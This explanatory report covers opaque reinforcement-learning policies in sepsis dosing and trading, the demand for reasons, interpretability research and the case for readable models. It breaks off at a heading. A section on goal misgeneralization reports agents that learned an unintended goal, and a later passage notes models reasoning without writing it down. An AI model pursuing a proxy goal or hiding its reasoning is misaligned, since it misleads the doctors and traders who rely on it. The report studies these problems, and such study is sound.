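# Opaque neural network policies in medicine and finance, and why people want reasons for an agent's actions

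## Learned policies and the people who rely on them

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes a changing situation and acts on it, such as software that recommends a drug dose every four hours or decides each day how to divide money among stocks. Engineers can write a policy by hand, but increasingly they have a computer learn it from data. The learned policy is often a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs score well.

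A doctor or trader using a neural network policy usually cannot tell why it selected one action over another. This is serious because someone else's life or money is at stake and professionals have to answer for their decisions. People disagree about the remedy. Some would allow only policies that a person can understand. Others would keep the opaque policy and attach an explanation, or would require good test results but no reasons. Still others believe patients and borrowers are owed reasons whatever the test results.

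### States, actions and rewards

Most of the agents in this debate come from reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible over a sequence of decisions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) gives the standard formulation, in which the agent receives a state s, a description of the situation, and takes an action a at each step. The situation then changes, and the agent receives a reward r, a number that scores what just happened. In the clinical version described in *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), the state contains the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results, the action is a treatment, and the reward may combine short-term severity scores with eventual survival.

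The agent's aim is a high return, meaning the total reward from now until the end, with later rewards counting for a little less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 18 steps away counts for about 83 per cent of its full value.

Mathematicians write the policy as π. Some policies name one action for each state. Others give probabilities, and π(a|s) is then the probability of taking action a in state s. The Q-value, Q(s,a), is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Anyone who has good Q-values has a policy too, since the agent can simply pick the action with the highest one. A common way to learn them, Q-learning, starts from guesses and corrects them after every step:

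Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which adds the reward just received to the best Q-value available in the next state s′. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. If one dose ends up with a Q-value of 80 and another with 60, the agent recommends the first, but the two numbers don't include the reason it is better.

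Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which nobody would permit on intensive care patients. Medical researchers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from records of past decisions. But a record contains only the outcome of the treatment the patient got, not the outcomes other treatments would have had. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) explain that a policy that imitates clinicians stays close to the evidence but only reproduces current practice, while one that maximises estimated value tends to choose the treatments that the records support least.

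### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical example concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree on the right balance between the two. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents an agent that recommends a dose of each.

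They built it from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital, training it on four fifths of them, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from other American hospitals. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's history into four-hour blocks, with 48 variables per block: age and other demographics, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, and the fluids and drugs already given.

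A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar patients. Each group became a state, and death and discharge were two more. A new patient is assigned to the group whose average values are closest to the patient's own, as Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) explain in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. The researchers divided each drug into five levels, one for no drug and four for the quartiles of the doses that doctors had given. Combining the five levels of fluid with the five of vasopressor gives 25 possible actions. The levels are broad, and the top fluid level covers every dose above 530 millilitres in four hours.

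The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, and there were no other rewards. The researchers counted how often patients in each state, after each dose, moved to each other state, and discarded any transition that occurred fewer than five times. An algorithm then used those counts to compute the best policy, starting with a random one and repeatedly calculating its value and improving it until nothing changed.

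The resulting policy is a lookup table with 750 rows, each giving one recommended dose, and would fit on about twenty printed pages. But a doctor who found the right row would not learn the reason for the dose, which depends on thousands of transition counts and a grouping over 48 variables that nobody can check by eye at a bedside. A policy can therefore be hard to understand even if it doesn't use a neural network.

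Doctors would also notice how far the AI Clinician's doses depart from practice. Patients in the test hospitals received vasopressors 17 per cent of the time, but would have received them 30 per cent of the time under its recommendations. Replying to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) stressed that the system could choose only among doses that clinicians gave fairly often. But by their own count, in 237 of the 750 states, 5 per cent of patients or fewer had received the recommended dose. They also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device, though researchers have since tried it on intensive care doctors in experiments and begun evaluating it prospectively.

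Other versions replace the table with a neural network. The first predates the 2018 paper, though it built on a 2016 workshop version of the table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) fed the 48 numbers straight into a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, which outputs a Q-value for each of the 25 doses. The connections into those two layers alone number about 22,500. Because there are no clusters, a slightly different blood test can shift all 25 values a little, whereas in the table it would either move the patient to another row or change nothing. The reward also differed, with 15 points added at the end if the patient survived or subtracted if the patient died, and small adjustments along the way for changes in organ failure and blood lactate. Raghu and colleagues warned against relying on the policy for the sickest patients,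 for whom they had little data. Later, *A dosing strategy model of deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the AI Clinician's core algorithm with another deep reinforcement learning method.

### An agent that trades

Finance has two standard tasks of this kind. In the first, the agent manages a portfolio. *Plan Before You Trade* (Go, Deb and Banerjee, 2026) uses 28 large American stocks and describes each by 11 figures computed from its daily prices, such as yesterday's change and the average price over the last 30 days relative to today's, for a total of 308 inputs. The action is a set of 29 weights, one for each stock and one for cash, which cannot be negative and must add up to one. The reward is the change in the portfolio's value over the next day, after trading costs. Moving $10,000 from one stock to another costs $20 in this set-up.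 During training the reward includes no penalty for risk, so apart from discounting, a steady gain and a volatile one of the same size earn the same total reward.

In the second task the agent receives a large order and splits it up. Buying everything at once pushes the price up, and buying slowly exposes the trader to whatever the market does in the meantime. The agent of Espana, Hafsi and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models*, takes in the time, the inventory, the price and the number of shares on offer, and a neural network estimates Q-values for how much to buy next. The goal is a low implementation shortfall:

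shortfall = total amount paid − (number of shares × price at the start)

If 10,000 shares stood at $50.00 when the order arrived and the agent paid $50.04 on average, the shortfall is $400.

Historical data can be more useful for the trading tasks than for sepsis treatment. Go and colleagues assume that their agent trades too little to move prices, so they can use historical prices to calculate what a different portfolio would have earned. Hospital records cannot show how a patient would have responded to a different dose. Large orders, however, move the market in ways that old data cannot show, so Espana and colleagues trained their agent in a simulated market with settings based on trading in France Télécom shares between 2010 and 2012.

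Banks already use such agents. Royal Bank of Canada executes clients' orders with Aiden, which RBC Borealis' *About Aiden* describes as a deep reinforcement learning system. One version takes in more than 300 data inputs, according to a statement from the bank that Finextra published.

### Agents built on language models

An agent built on a large language model also has a neural policy. Its state is the text in front of it, and its action is the text it produces. That text may include tool calls, which are structured requests that make other software do something, such as look up a record or place an order. Pei and colleagues built a sepsis policy this way, without tool calls. Their model reads labelled entries (heart rate 74, normal) and replies with a short code for one of 25 dose combinations. Since only 25 codes are valid, the researchers can compute the probability π(a|s) of each one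 exactly. A separate numerical model chooses among doses sampled from those probabilities. Another language model then writes a fluent rationale for the doctor to read, but this rationale plays no part in choosing the dose.

### Who asks for reasons

Different people depend on these agents, and they want to know different things.

| Field | Stakeholder | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Clinician at the bedside | Should I give this patient this dose or overrule it? |
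| Medicine | Patient | Why did my doctor follow the software's advice? |
| Medicine | Hospital | Does it work on our patients, and who answers for harm? |
| Medicine | Device regulator | What shows that it is safe enough for its intended use? |
| Finance | Trader | Why is it buying now, and should I step in? |
| Finance | Risk manager | How much could it lose, and in what kind of market? |
| Finance | Client | Did the firm handle my money or my order well? |
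| Finance | Financial supervisor | Does the firm control this agent, and who is responsible for it? |

People want reasons partly because they can learn little about a decision from a single outcome. Roughly one in five patients with sepsis dies within 90 days, so one death does not show that the dose was wrong. A client who sees a $400 shortfall cannot tell whether the agent traded badly or the market happened to rise. Someone who must judge one decision, without waiting to see how a thousand others turn out, will naturally ask why the agent made it.

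Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, examine the clinician's position using the AI Clinician as an example. Philosophers commonly hold people responsible for an action only if they had control over it and understood it well enough, and Habli and colleagues argue that handing part of the decision to software weakens both conditions. They think calling the software advisory does not help much, because doctors either form their own opinion first, in which case the software adds little, or accept the dose blindly. Doctors could also check the system's reasons, but only if they have access to them. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor may disregard a very abnormal blood result as a probable laboratory error, while the software treats it as accurate. A doctor who knew that the recommended dose depended on that result could easily decide to overrule the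 recommendation.

Habli and colleagues would answer the regulator's question with a safety case, a document in which developers argue from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use. They want developers to keep revising it after the system enters service. Nagendran and colleagues report that regulators also call for explanations, as do clinicians and AI researchers.

In finance, the risk manager's worry follows directly from the reward. Go and colleagues' method adjusts a trained policy before each trade using a price forecast. With one of their policies, it raised the average yearly return on the American stocks from 13.4 to 23.6 per cent, but the average worst fall from a peak also grew, from 9.9 to 12.4 per cent. The adjustments accumulate, so a risk manager who reviewed the network on Monday would be supervising a slightly different one on Tuesday. When Royal Bank of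 Canada launched its AI-powered trading platform, Aiden, in October 2020, its announcement offered clients better results and insights in a "measurable and explainable way" (reproduced in Markets Media's *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform*, 2020).

### Opaque, readable and explained afterwards

A policy is opaque if the people relying on it cannot follow its reasons for an action, even if they can inspect every parameter. A readable policy, also called inherently interpretable in the literature, has a form that a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree or a handful of rules. A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque policy's action that a separate method produces after training.

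Saulières's survey puts 34 works that train a readable copy to imitate an opaque policy in the same category as 54 that learn a readable policy directly. But if the opaque policy still chooses the dose, the copy is only an explanation of that policy and can be wrong.

To explain the AI Clinician's recommendations after the fact, its developers trained a second model, a large collection of decision trees, to predict when the system would recommend each drug. They then identified which variables mattered most for the prediction, and took this as evidence that the recommendations rested on sensible clinical measurements. In the 2019 reply, they agreed with their critics that the method does not make the system interpretable for an individual patient, which is what a doctor needs when prescribing.

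## Why a neural network policy is hard to understand

The developers of the AI Clinician published their method, but doctors still could not tell why it recommended a particular dose. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. A firm or government may keep its algorithm secret to protect an advantage or to stop people from gaming it. Most people lack the training to read code and mathematics. People may also be unable to follow the computation itself because of its scale and form.

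Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy, and an expert can make up for other people's lack of training. Royal Bank of Canada, for example, could give every parameter of its trading agent Aiden to a supervisor who employs specialists. But the scale and form of a policy's computation are enough to make it hard to understand. A reinforcement learning specialist with all the parameters of a sepsis policy, the training code and the patient's record can reproduce the recommended dose exactly and still be unable to give the doctor a reason for it.

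### What 26,009 parameters contain

The sepsis network of Raghu and colleagues has 48 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units and 25 outputs, one for each dose. In a plain network of that shape, each hidden unit, or neuron, multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the results. It then adds one more adjustable number, called a bias. If the total is positive the unit passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. The output layer does the same sums without the cut-off at zero. The parameters are the weights and biases:

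First hidden layer: 48 × 128 + 128 = 6,272

Second hidden layer: 128 × 128 + 128 = 16,512

Output layer: 128 × 25 + 25 = 3,225

Total: 26,009

This network is tiny by current standards. Calculating one patient's 25 Q-values takes 25,728 multiplications, which a person could do by hand in about three days of nonstop work at ten seconds each. They would have the right dose but not know why it was right. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* points out that the same is true of much larger networks, where researchers know the arithmetic exactly but not why it produces the behaviour they see.

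Suppose the weight on the connection from blood lactate to hidden unit 17 is 0.31. Lactate tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen, but this weight alone doesn't show how seriously the policy treats that danger. Unit 17 passes something on only if its total is above zero, and the other 47 inputs contribute to that total. Its output then goes through positive and negative weights to 128 more units, each with its own cut-off. Lactate can affect any one dose's Q-value by 128 × 128 = 16,384 routes, and the patient's other numbers determine which routes are active. The same rise in lactate can therefore raise a dose's Q-value for one patient and lower it for another.

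Different lists of parameters can produce the same policy. If an engineer swaps unit 17 with unit 90, along with all their connections, 354 parameters change places and every recommendation stays the same. So a weight has meaning only through its place in the whole network, which a doctor cannot hold in mind.

### Sixty thousand inputs

The sepsis policy starts from quantities that doctors already use, but raw sensor and market data are harder to interpret. An electrocardiogram (ECG) typically records the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles, called leads. At 500 measurements a second for each lead, a ten-second recording contains 60,000 numbers. Connecting all of them to 128 hidden units would take 7.68 million weights in the first layer. Engineers usually avoid this by applying one small set of weights repeatedly along the recording, but the network still receives all 60,000 numbers.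 In finance, the comparable input is the order book, which lists the standing offers to buy and sell a share at each price. A snapshot of the ten best prices on each side, with the number of shares at each, contains 40 numbers, so 100 snapshots contain 4,000.

None of those numbers means anything alone. The 1,706th measurement in a lead is the voltage about 3.4 seconds into the recording. In one patient that moment falls on the tall spike of a heartbeat, and in another on the flat stretch between beats. If the nurse had pressed the button a fifth of a second later, the same measurement would have captured a different point in the patient's heartbeat cycle. Order books have the same problem, because the fifth-best buying price becomes the fourth-best as soon as a trader cancels the only order at the best price.

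With images, too, a model that is easy to read may take its inputs from an opaque neural network. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, wanted a simple statistical model of chest X-rays to compare with their neural networks. Because a pixel has no stable meaning from one X-ray to the next, they first used a neural network to extract 1,024 features from each image, then fitted the simple model to those features.

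The inputs also overlap, which makes it ambiguous which of them mattered. In an ECG, the voltage in lead III always equals lead II minus lead I. If one network uses lead III and an otherwise identical network uses lead II minus lead I, lead III matters only to the first, but no real ECG would make their answers differ. Four of the 12 leads can be calculated from the others in this way, so a third of the 60,000 numbers are redundant.

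Most overlapping inputs carry similar but not identical information. Neighbouring ECG measurements, for example, are two thousandths of a second apart and nearly equal. An engineer could test whether one measurement matters by changing it alone, but this creates a jagged trace that no heart produces, and the network's response to it may reveal little about how it handles patients. Changing the neighbours too gives a more natural trace, but the test then measures the effect of a group of measurements, and the result depends on which group the engineer chose.

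### Cues that nobody intended

Training strengthens a network's reliance on any cue that helps predict the right answer in the data, even one a doctor would not accept as evidence. Researchers call such an unintended cue a shortcut.

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. Their first training set combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, collected from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital that showed no COVID-19. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

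To find the cause, the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, though these maps have flaws. They often highlighted the small markers that distinguish the left side of the body from the right. The researchers then swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the "positive" marker and fell for the other, and both changes were larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an image also raised the odds, apparently because patients in the two sources had been positioned differently.

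Smaller models did no better, so the network's size was not the cause. A second training set, with positive and negative X-rays from the same Spanish region, did not solve the problem either. Other evidence suggested that networks can learn real signs of the disease in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these signs accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. They also warned that some shortcuts work in new hospitals too. For example, a network that can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray may do well anywhere that more men than women have the disease.

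Better data can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test a dataset for one shortcut. They detected telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a public COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. However, these networks can detect only the shortcuts their developers thought to test for.

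*Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a case from photoacoustic imaging, which uses light and ultrasound to picture tissue. Networks could reach high diagnostic accuracy by recognising the machine that took the picture, without detecting disease in the tissue. Developers choose what the network should predict, but "we have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction", as Unberath, a specialist in medical AI, said in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*.

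### An agent with the wrong goal

These networks only label images, but an agent can learn a wrong goal in much the same way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, dodging as skilfully as before.

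The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only by reaching the coin. But going to the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. In another game, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. No one could have known in advance from the reward or the training scores that the agent had learned the colour rather than the shape.

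Test scores can also be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59 per cent of levels, which might look like partial success, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

A small change to the training levels can correct the problem in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that replicated the experiment, found that it was enough to place the coins at random within the last fifth of the level. But someone has to suspect the confusion first. A trading agent that learned from a decade of rising technology shares might have learned only to hold technology shares, and its record over that decade would look the same whether or not it had.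 A hospital also cannot assign treatments at random to its sepsis patients to find out what its policy has learned.

### Reasons that lie outside the patient's record

When a neural network policy takes a sequence of actions, the reason for one of them may not be in the current data. By contrast, a doctor who questions a diagnosis based on an X-ray can at least look for the reason in the image.

It may lie in the future. The AI Clinician's only reward is +100 for survival or −100 for death. If p is the estimated chance of survival, then, ignoring the discount for later rewards,

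Q = 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

A dose with a Q-value of 80 therefore corresponds to a 90 per cent chance of survival, and one with a Q-value of 60 to an 80 per cent chance. That comparison is useful to a doctor, but it leaves out what is expected to happen between the dose and the outcome. The better dose might protect the kidneys on the second day or prevent a collapse in the next hour. The algorithm has averaged all such possibilities into one number.

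A Q-value also assumes that the policy will choose every later dose. The AI Clinician might favour a small amount of fluid now because it would start a vasopressor four hours later. A doctor who accepts the first recommendation but rejects the second has given a dose that made sense only as part of a plan the doctor never saw.

The reason for an action may also lie in the reward used in training. Raghu and colleagues gave their network small intermediate rewards, so a dose can score highest partly because it should improve a blood test by the next reading. If the portfolio agent of Go and colleagues puts most of a client's money into one volatile stock, part of the explanation is that its training reward had no penalty for risk. Studying the prices the agent received would not reveal this.

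Finally, a policy's action may reflect the habits of the people whose records trained it. Doctors tend to give high doses of vasopressors to the sickest patients, many of whom die whatever the treatment. Unless the 48 variables capture how sick those patients were, the drug will look more dangerous in the records than it is, and the policy will avoid it. Errors in the recorded timing of doses can also distort a policy. Trading agents can similarly pick up quirks from a simulator. A purchase by Espana and colleagues' agent that looks odd today may have been a good move in the simulated market where the agent trained.

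### Evidence that networks are easier to read than researchers thought

Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons were not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activity as a larger set of cleaner features, which meant they were studying an approximation of the first network.

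Several groups challenged this pessimistic view in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a language model's workings as compactly as the features of sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* brought the argument to a wide audience. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, and had helped find the original evidence for the pessimistic view.

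The essay examines a language model called Qwen3-32B and counts each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. It estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs have a history that explains the mixture. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

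In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion that followed in November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a related model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is good evidence that the descriptions are right, because a vague or wrong one would not predict which passages activate the neuron. Some neurons still responded to a mix of things.

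Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron activates for two unrelated topics, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a single fact wrong, although these neurons mostly represented related concepts.

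Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) summarises two objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that researchers understand at below 0.01 per cent.

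The two sides are partly measuring different things, since someone can know what most neurons do and still not know how they combine to produce a decision. The combinations are large. In the experiment by Tigges and colleagues, 320 neurons stayed on in each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. A language model that recommends a sepsis dose, like that of Pei and colleagues, first reads a list of vital signs and test results. Even with a perfect label on every neuron, the full account of one dose would run to many thousands of entries.

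Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now gives priority to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. The team made this change partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than Anthropic's earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning. A doctor or trader who uses an agent built on such a model cannot assume that its written reasoning is complete.

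### Reading an agent's plan

The work on neurons is about text and image models. But in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a reinforcement learning agent and found something much closer to a reason for an action.

Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. The agent learned by trial and error, without any built-in procedure for planning ahead. The researchers guessed that it might still represent, for each square, the direction, if any, in which it would next push a box off that square. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to read this from the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for the square. The possible answers were up, down,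 left, right and never.

The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows, the arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The agent seemed to build these routes from both ends at once and to replace those that would not work. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

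A probe can pick up information that the network holds but never uses, so the researchers also tested whether the plans affected the agent's moves. They prepared 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box along either kind of route. In each level they altered the network's internal numbers to favour the long route. The agent then walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on which layer they altered, and pushed the box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent. Random alterations of similar size led it to take the long route at most 34 per cent of the time on average.

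So an observer can truthfully say that this agent stepped left because it was about to push a box around a wall. But Sokoban is an unusually easy case. The agent receives 448 numbers, each with a fixed meaning, the network's layout matches the board square by square, and the game involves no chance. Even so, the researchers had to guess the right concepts before they could look for them.

Researchers could try the same method on a sepsis policy. They could use a probe to look for a forecast that the patient will need a vasopressor within 12 hours, then alter that forecast and see whether the recommended dose changed. If it did, the doctor would know that the dose depended partly on that forecast. The doctor would still not know which findings had led to the forecast, or whether it was right for this patient. The method would also miss any concept that nobody had thought to look for.

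Some of those concepts may have no name in medicine. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an experiment by Been Kim of Google DeepMind in which chess grandmasters learned concepts from the chess program AlphaZero by solving puzzles, without any explanation in words. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas, but it is hard to judge how completely. They were among the best players in the world and had time to practise, whereas a doctor in intensive care may have only a few minutes.

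None of these studies examined a policy that doses patients or trades shares, and a doctor's question is usually narrower than the ones they address. The doctor in Habli and colleagues' example only needs to know whether the recommended dose depends on one suspect blood result. An engineer could check this by replacing the suspect result with a normal one and running the network again to see whether the dose changes, whereas labels on neurons would not answer the question quickly.

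## The view that only readable policies should be used

One view is that because neural networks are hard to understand, they should not be used where a mistake could seriously harm someone. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build readable models for such decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. The paper is mainly about predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, but the argument also applies to policies that choose doses or trades.

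### The argument

The first premise is that an explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere. Suppose a developer explains an opaque model by training a simple one to imitate it. Nobody would need the opaque model if the two agreed in every case. But if they agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

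A model that always gives the same outputs as another may still use different inputs. In American crime data, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a model built on race could closely imitate one that never receives it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Its journalists approximated COMPAS with a model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too.

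This premise applies to explanations that stand in for the whole model, not to direct tests such as replacing one suspect blood result.

The second premise is that a readable model shows its own reasons, so people can check it for errors and see what it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who knew this could allow for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks have a 1 per cent chance of mistyping each fact, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. For a model with three inputs, it is about 3 per cent.

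The third premise is that making a policy readable usually does not reduce its accuracy on structured data, meaning tables whose columns each represent something clear, such as age or debt. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Researchers gained much more by reading the results to find and correct errors in the data.

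There is also a theoretical reason to expect this, which Rudin offers as a hypothesis. A limited dataset often allows many different models to do almost equally well, and the larger this group, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Rudin warns that the simple model may be hard to find.

Rudin concludes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators could ban an opaque model whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Rudin accepts that some tasks may require an opaque model, but had not encountered such a task in years of work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

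### What a readable policy looks like

A readable model can be a list of rules. An algorithm called CORELS, which Rudin helped develop, produced this one to predict whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
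4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS. CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of cases wrong + λ × number of rules

At λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if that rule corrects at least 1 per cent of the cases. The same approach can produce scoring systems, which add up a few whole-number points for each patient. Doctors already use hundreds of such systems.

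A policy can also be a short program. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, give one for MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak engine must rock a car back and forth to get it out of a valley. The program computes three scores from the car's position p and velocity v, and takes the action with the highest:

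Push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575

Coast: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630

Push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car moving right at 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the program pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the program pushes left. A reader can therefore work out that, in this part of the valley, the program pushes the car in the direction it is already moving.

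The most common readable policy is a decision tree. Each branching point, or node, is a question about one input, such as whether blood lactate is above 2. The answer leads to another node or to a leaf, which specifies the action.

### Copying a neural network into a tree

Trees are hard to train by trial and error, because changing a question near the top redirects every case below it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a neural network first and copy it. Their algorithm, VIPER, has five steps:

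1. Train a neural network policy and obtain its Q-values.
2. Run the network and record each state it meets, with the action it takes there.
3. Draw a training set from the records, favouring states where a wrong action is costly, and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the tree and record the states it meets, labelling each with the action the network would have taken. Add these to the records.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the best tree.

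Step 4 is necessary because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in a state the network never reached, and the tree needs to learn how to recover.

In step 3, the chance of drawing a state s is proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s,a)

V(s) is the expected return if the network chooses the action, and min Q(s,a) is the Q-value of the worst action. Suppose a patient's best dose has a Q-value of 80 and the worst has 76. The weight is 4, and a mistake hardly matters. If another patient's values are 80 and 20, the weight is 60, and that patient appears in the training set 15 times as often. With the AI Clinician's rewards, the worst dose would lower the second patient's chance of survival from 90 to 60 per cent.

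Bastani and colleagues show why it isn't enough to count a policy's mistakes, meaning the places where it departs from the best policy. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with a large prize down a turning near the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The best policy is to go left and take the turning. A policy of always going left departs from it only at the turning but earns nothing, while always going right is almost always a mistake but earns nearly as much as the best policy.

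The weighting produces much smaller trees. On a version of the video game Pong that represents the screen as seven numbers, VIPER matched the network's perfect score with 769 nodes, while a similar method without the weights needed 7,967.

In a simpler game with one paddle, a tree of 31 nodes also played perfectly in tests. The researchers then had a program search for any starting position from which the tree would lose, and it found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. They corrected this by adding one node at the top of the tree and proved that the new tree never loses. Copying the network into a tree had introduced this fault, but nobody could prove that the original network had no faults of its own.

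### Learning a tree directly

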